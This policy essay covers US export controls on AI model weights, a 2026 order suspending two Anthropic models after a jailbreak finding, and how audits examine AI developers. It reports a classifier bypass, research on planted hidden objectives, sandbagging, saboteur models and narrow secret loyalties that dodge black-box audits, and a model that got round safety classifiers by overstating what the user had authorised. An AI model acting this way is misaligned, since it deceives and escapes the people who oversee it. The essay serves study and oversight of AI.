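American export law covers information as well as goods. It defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A company releases technology or source code when it reveals either to a foreign person. A foreign person is an individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated elsewhere.

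Releasing controlled technology inside the United States counts as a deemed export to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in San Francisco gives a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats the design as exported to China. The rule does not apply if the engineer has a green card.

BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. It can also use an is-informed letter to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and often a first step towards a public restriction. Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025, according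 to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company may still apply for a licence, but it has to stop the transactions until it gets one, so BIS can use the letter as a ban for as long as it wishes.

### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its national chip allowances, also created a category called 4E091 for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. About 33,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would take 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because the two generally rise together and developers set a compute budget before training begins. BIS acknowledged that a better measure might emerge.

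Sending such weights to any other country would have required a licence. Applications for most countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the 18 close allies would have had a presumption of approval, and companies based there could usually have skipped the application if they met security conditions. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a closed model trained on controlled chips in the Gulf, for example, would have come under American jurisdiction.

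The rule placed no new restriction on API access, because BIS wanted the rest of the world to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also exempted employees of American and allied companies from the deemed export requirement, so that a developer's foreign engineers could keep working with the weights.

Published weights were exempt altogether. In early 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. The threshold for closed models then rose with the best open one. Let O be the number of operations needed to train a closed model as capable as the best published model:

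- The control covered closed weights only above 10^26 or O, whichever was higher.
- A company could train a published model further and export the result freely if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of O, whichever was higher.

If O reached 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence, and a company could train an open model further with up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations without making it subject to export controls.

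Exempting models weaker than the best open-weight model is sound, since there is little reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone can download. The exemption also means that whoever publishes the strongest open weights determines how much of the American industry the rule covers, and by 2026 that was a Chinese company. Open-weight models were perhaps six months behind the leading American models, so 4E091 would have covered a new American model for roughly its first six months.

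The control would also have changed little about how developers behave. BIS thought they were already holding their best weights closely, and a licence requirement would not have stopped spies. The main effect would have been on where American companies stored their models abroad and how well they guarded them there. The category stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026 along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

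### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests about attacking computers.

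No classifier catches every jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had said at the launch that some would succeed. It therefore set the classifiers to also block a wide range of probably harmless requests, so that a user who got past them would most likely get answers only to those requests. Testers including the American government and the British AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before release.

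Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The researchers' report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

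Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had so far received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process based on technical facts.

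The government first eased the restrictions two weeks later, on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, for users the government had chosen, while the public still had access to neither model.

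OpenAI was in a similar position, though without a published order. The administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI had also said such government reviews were not sustainable.

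Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to major new models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that officials had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove 2026).

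### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official defence of the order in July, at a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the order followed a call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House, he would neither confirm nor deny that there had been a complaint. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments, but the department has not published this one.

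There is a reasonable case for acting first and explaining later. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that an earlier preview had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. An official who learns of one flaw in them cannot know over a weekend how many more there are, and publishing the details would help attackers find them.

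Anthropic's later tests suggest the finding was minor, though. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The company also says researchers at the government's own centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It remains unclear whether a harmless bypass is a warning of a harmful one. Anthropic says this is unlikely because it blocks a wide range of requests, and officials have published no evidence to the contrary.

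### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

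Neither power applies without an export, re-export or transfer. Until June 2026, BIS consistently held that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies had relied on them widely, and they were still on the agency's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have little purpose if BIS could already control such access.

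The word "release" raises the same problem for users inside the United States. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access alone reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model.

Commerce could respond that distillation lets users extract part of a model through its answers. The essay replies by comparing distillation to recovering a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, the translated version that computers run. A skilled person can do this laboriously, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect, since developers distil models routinely and at scale. But the concern that officials raised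 with Anthropic was hacking through a jailbreak, which doesn't require extracting anything from the model.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another route, in which a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would also address a real problem, since frontier models can probably produce technical information that export law already restricts, as a Just Security article on model outputs pointed out. The law, though, was written for fixed information passing between known parties. Rozenshtein's route is also hard to apply to Lutnick's letter, which named the two models but did not mention any particular answers or any controlled item they would help to build.

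Employees who handle the weights were among the first people Commerce exempted, although the order was easiest to justify for them, since giving someone a working copy of a model probably does release technology.

Its worldwide reach is harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some public basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that provision against every foreign person in every country. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

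Kessler testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, because the three departments that BIS consults on licence applications do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. He may well be right about the letters, but that does not settle whether a letter can also replace the process for identifying an emerging technology.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The arguments published since then about ordinary users look stronger against the Commerce Department than for it.

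Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The court might have decided that question, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later while the case was still pending, which left little for an injunction to stop. Legion could reply that the department might impose similar controls on the next model. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing.

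### Fast, secret and aimed at one company

The letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 within hours, along with Fable 5, which it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Diffusion Rule took a year to prepare and gave companies four months to comply, and by the end of those four months a new administration had abandoned it. If a model really were helping people attack power grids, an ordinary rule could not stop it nearly as quickly as the letter did.

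The speed depended on Anthropic holding the weights and obeying the order. A letter to Meta about a model it had already published would have had no effect, and BIS has no comparable power over Moonshot. The order also covered only two models from one developer. According to Anthropic, competitors' models could do everything in the Amazon report. An attacker seeking that level of help could have switched to another product the same evening. The four House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, but it has published no such evaluation.

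Secrecy made it harder to trust the choice of target. The public first read the letter on 16 June, after Bloomberg obtained it. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Nothing in the public record proves this, but a published standard would have been the simplest way to rule it out.

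The basic facts are in dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said nobody had shown it one that led to a harmful result. The think tank worries that companies will become less open about vulnerabilities if disclosing them can get a product recalled. That worry is well founded, because the affair began when one company's researchers reported a flaw in another company's model.

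The June order harmed allies more than it needed to. Under 4E091, British, Canadian or Japanese companies would have had an easy route even to the weights, and the rule did not restrict anyone's API access. The June order treated a hospital in Toronto the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski add that these customers had no contractual remedy. HSF Kramer advises businesses that depend on American models to plan for losing them suddenly, and some will presumably consider Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

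Most of this damage occurred because there was no option between doing nothing and a worldwide ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and of proportionate remedies. The eventual remedy was a new classifier. An order requiring Anthropic to block the technique within a few days or face a shutdown would probably have achieved as much.

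A milder order still needs some agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it opens up
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

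Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. The companies writing this scale benefit from low scores, so a government would want its own testers to apply the scale.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put such a standard into export law through 0Y521, its holding category for items not yet placed on the main control list. BIS could use that category to publish the technical features that make a model controlled. Every American developer would then face the same threshold and know it before releasing a model. The rule would still not cover foreign models or published weights, and developers would have an incentive to build just under a public threshold, as Nvidia did with chips.

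The order also shows that a model export control can affect the concentration of AI capability abroad. It kept two American models from foreign states and companies, but put no limit on what Anthropic's American staff or the American government could do with them. The list of approved organisations gave officials a say in who else could use Mythos 5, which raises the separate question of whether the order increased concentration at home.

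### Model controls since June

The June order and 4E091 are no longer in effect. The controls that BIS issued in November 2026 apply to chips, chip production and rented compute. The conditions for H200 sales to China still include a narrower restriction on weights, which limits who may receive weights trained on those chips.

BIS can still send another letter, and officials have cited that power as a reason for developers to cooperate. Kessler told the House that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he said, the framework was the president's executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to show the government new models voluntarily before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Because BIS sends these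 letters privately, the public might not know if another developer had received one.

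## How audits and red-team tests examine a developer

The June order limited who could use two of Anthropic's models. It did not reveal who inside the company had access to models unknown to outsiders, or what they did with them. Audits are meant to find this out, so they apply mostly to the concentration of capability in a few people inside a developer.

### One model or a whole company

A red-team test examines a model. The tests of Fable 5 before its release measured how hard it was to bypass its safeguards, but they could not show what the less restricted Mythos 5 would do for the people with access to it, or which employees could use a version with no safeguards.

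An audit examines the company as a whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor wrongly generalises to the company from an accurate finding about one part of it. A developer has many versions of its models, including research models and custom versions for particular customers, and the flagship may behave better than the rest. Staff may connect a new tool or relax a filter the week after the test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The public service may be well defended while the model's weights are poorly guarded, so a thief could get the model without the safeguards the testers examined. Auditors therefore have to look at the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as its models.

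### From scope to follow-up

An audit begins with a contract that sets which risks and which parts of the company the auditor will examine, and against what standard. The standard may be the company's own policies, the law or good industry practice. Ideally, the auditor also writes down the questions and the criteria for passing before seeing any results, so nobody can adjust the test to fit the outcome. A narrow scope can let a company pass without anyone examining its riskiest work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something.

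The company then provides access, often on its own premises or on monitored laptops, because the auditor will see trade secrets. In return, it promises not to look at the auditor's test questions or train on them. The auditor can hide marker data among the questions to check later whether the company kept that promise.

The auditor then runs private tests, tries to break the safeguards, reads release checklists and decision logs, and asks staff how things work in practice. For example, a written rule may require the safety team to approve a release beforehand, while engineers say the approval usually comes afterwards.

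The auditor also checks the company's claims by repeating a sample of its internal tests and confirming that customers get the same model the auditor is examining. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors, and the auditor keeps a record of the company's objections. The final report states what the audit covered and left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a summary. This suits most findings but is awkward when a finding concerns the chief executive.

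An audit's conclusions hold only while the facts behind them stay the same. Auditors might re-examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happens, and monitor the behaviour of the publicly available service continuously. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed the change.

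### What each kind of access allows

Black-box access lets auditors use a model through an API. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data, and grey-box access is anything in between.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| API to a released model | Whether testers could trigger dangerous behaviour in the time they had | Other models; behaviour that nobody triggered |
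| Versions without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Who inside the company has such versions |
| Model internals | Whether internal activity points to deception or withheld ability | A great deal, since the methods are immature |
| Training data and code | Where a behaviour came from; whether somebody planted examples | Anything the company left out of the sample |
| Compute records | Whether there was room for a large undisclosed training run | Small changes to existing models |
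| Documents and staff | Who decides, and whether people follow the rules | What staff conceal or do not know |

Auditors can use compute records to estimate how much computing a developer could have used for secret training. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its records reliably account for 95 per cent of them, at most 10.8 million are unexplained. That is far too little for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the auditor can rule out a secret frontier model trained from scratch in that period, but it is still nearly four times what DeepSeek needed to train V3. Secret changes to an existing model are much harder to rule out, because making a model secretly loyal to someone may take only a short extra round of training, which is hard to spot among thousands of legitimate jobs.

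### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API to several versions of one system; some documents and key staff | Glaring failures | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
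| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; compute allocation records; interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked tests, gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision; detailed compute accounts | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion |
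| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new evasion techniques |

As of January 2026, the most rigorous audits in practice reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues cite as an early example a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in common methods and in protecting their secrets.

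Cost is not the main obstacle to auditing. By one loose estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. At the average price in the Thai smuggling order, $1 million would buy four or five AI servers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder because the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. An employee can carry weights out on a USB stick or switch off a safety feature in seconds, and proving that nobody did so means accounting for nearly everything the company does. The proof also goes out of date immediately, so it requires continuous monitoring. The information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a competitor or spy would most want.

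Some partial remedies are simple, such as rewarding whistleblowers and placing auditors permanently inside the company. Others are technical, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company mathematically prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Current methods are too slow for frontier systems. Researchers have run tests that kept both the model and the questions secret, but only on small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only if serious investment began soon.

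### What an audit would have to check for concentration

The framework covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. None of them explicitly includes concentration of power. Brundage and colleagues also leave out structural risks, which arise as AI reshapes the institutions around it.

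An auditor could stretch the category of misuse to cover a chief executive who used an unguarded model to plan a seizure of power, and the category of tampering with critical systems to cover somebody who planted a secret loyalty in a model. But auditors judge conduct against a standard, so if company policy gives the chief executive unlimited use without logging, an audit against that policy will find the company in compliance.

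An audit aimed at concentration would need to answer at least these questions:

- Which models exist? The auditor needs a full inventory, including unreleased models and customer versions, and has to reconcile it with the compute records so that a large missing model shows up as unexplained computing.
- Who can use each model, and with how much compute? One person talking to an unreleased model has much less power than one person running 100,000 copies of it. The auditor should also ask whether anybody's use escapes the logs.
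- Who can remove the safeguards? This includes who holds versions that never had any, and whether one person can switch off a safeguard without a colleague's approval.
- Does any model secretly serve a person or group? The auditor has to examine the models and also find out who could have altered their training.

AAL-1 auditors could answer almost none of these questions, since they examine one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. AAL-2 auditors would have the allocation records and interviews to answer the second and third, provided nobody was deceiving them. But the danger is an executive who hides what he is doing, and catching one would probably require an AAL-3 audit.

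Developers already collect some of the evidence an audit would use. Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model also accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This matters for concentration because an insider who wants forbidden help may well start by claiming to have permission. Logs of this kind presumably also show who gave the instructions, which an outside auditor would want to see.

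### Alignment audits and the auditing game

Alignment audits are hard to judge because nobody knows whether an audit that finds no hidden objective or other unintended behaviour in a model missed something or had nothing to find. Researchers address this by planting a hidden objective in a model.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Their methods included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's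 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without access failed.

Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. The result still raises a concern about insiders, because the person who plants a hidden loyalty in a model may also control which data the auditors receive.

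A second game the same year concerned sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. A secretly loyal model could do this to hide its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

People who know which behaviours were planted in a model cannot repeat the same audit exercise, so researchers have increasingly given the auditor's role to AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

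*AuditBench* is a larger and harder test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training against confessing it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. The success rate was 35.5 per cent with ordinary conversation and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. For these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

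The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model would probably do better, though allowing ten guesses was generous. More surprisingly, tools for reading the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools, partly because the agent often saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. Deeper access evidently helps an auditor little if the auditor cannot interpret the evidence.

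Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing its own models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Five models is a small sample, but flipping a coin for each would get all five right only once in 32 tries. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch.

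### Finding a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, uses "principal" to mean the person or group a model secretly serves, which could be a hostile state or an executive at the developer. The paper notes that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Someone noticed this behavior, which is far from a planted loyalty.

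Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties by how many situations activate them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. An auditor has few chances to see a loyalty that rarely activates. One of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which trained models of three sizes to favour one politician in a harmful way, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. In test conversations with such users, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time, and they almost never showed it towards another politician.

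Five standard black-box methods, each tested on 30 answers per model, failed to detect a model's loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model served. Telling the auditor which situations activated the loyalty did not help. Once the auditor knew whom the model served, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers from the three main models. The unmodified models never gave such an answer, so even three in 30 would be grounds for suspicion. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples into a larger amount of ordinary data, the rate fell to at most one answer in 30.

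Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random conversations from the data were. When the planted set made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from it. When it made up about 3 per cent, one of the three did. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single real hit is enough to start an investigation.

This would be much harder at the scale of a frontier model. In each of these samples, about 2 per cent of the ordinary conversations also got the top rating. If one in a million conversations were planted, a random sample of 100 would include a planted one in only about one of every 10,000 audits. Screening a million conversations would produce around 20,000 false alarms for each planted example. The method is better suited to the smaller, curated datasets used in the later stages of training than to the trillions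 of words used at the start. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data.

Auditors can also read the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise signs of something such as deception. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and can catch deception that a model never puts into words. One of its test models steers business customers towards renting chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies this when asked, but behaves normally with users of the free service. An auditor who never posed as a business customer would see only the normal behaviour, so probes still depend on asking the right questions in the right role.

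The number of test conversations grows quickly if an auditor tries every possibility. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 for each combination of principal and activating situation, so 1,000 possible principals and 100 situations would require 2 million conversations. An auditor of the whole company can shorten the list by finding out who was able to alter the training data. If the auditor starts with 50 such people as the possible principals, the number falls to 100,000, which an automated agent could manage. The search would still miss a loyalty that an employee planted on behalf of somebody outside the company.

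## The limits of audits in practice and in law

In an audit of a real developer, unlike in the auditing experiments, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since 2025, and those reviews show unusually clearly what an outsider can establish.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

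Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company considers catastrophic harm from its models unlikely. One part makes this case for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

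On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also received written answers and interviewed staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 2026 review, but it did neither.

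The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

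A model that cannot carry out a long covert operation is fairly safe whatever its aims are. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and the limits of a model's ability are hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the June release, the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

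In May, METR (2026) had responded similarly to Anthropic's earlier report on automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no.

The risk report's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That claim presumably covers a secret loyalty planted by an insider, which is the danger that matters most for the concentration of AI capability in a few people. The public version of the report discusses the claim in less than a page.

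In response to Anthropic's comments on a draft of the October review, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had announced new terms for later work five days before the review came out. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions.

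### The company chooses what to show

The first results under closer access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster.

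That is a legitimate reason, but it means the public had little way to check METR's judgement on whether one company may be pulling ahead of the others.

Anthropic's public wording in August shows why outside readers matter. The company wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report had no reason to suspect that the models were so close to the threshold.

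METR's contract let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any audit contract could easily allow the same disclosures. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement for the whole industry, so that a developer cannot seek out a lenient auditor, and they want auditors to set their own criteria instead of confirming measurements that the company chose.

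Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators for themselves.

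Her objection is strong for misalignment, but it applies much less to most of what an auditor would ask about concentration. Who can use an unreleased model or remove its safeguards, for example, is a question of fact. The exception is detecting a secret loyalty, where the science is as immature as she says.

Voluntary reviews also make comparisons between developers unfair, because a developer that commissions no review has no bad review to explain. Anthropic, for example, has received harsh published criticism because it invited METR to conduct a review.

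### The company pays

In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep the client happy. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the harm this does in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required factories to hire private auditors. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent.

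The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment, but it suggests that a fairly simple reform can make private auditors much more honest.

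METR accepts no money from AI companies for its reviews but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers this a form of payment, since these companies sell access to their models. He also points to social ties, which METR discloses, between its staff and employees of AI companies, and to a research centre where METR works alongside some of those employees. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. He concludes that METR would not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

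The reviews are evidence that the evaluator was not trying to please Anthropic, because it told the public that the company's monitoring looked worse from the inside. But social ties can affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, even if it publishes criticism of a company's methods. An accusation against a particular executive would also be much harder to publish than a complaint about a survey.

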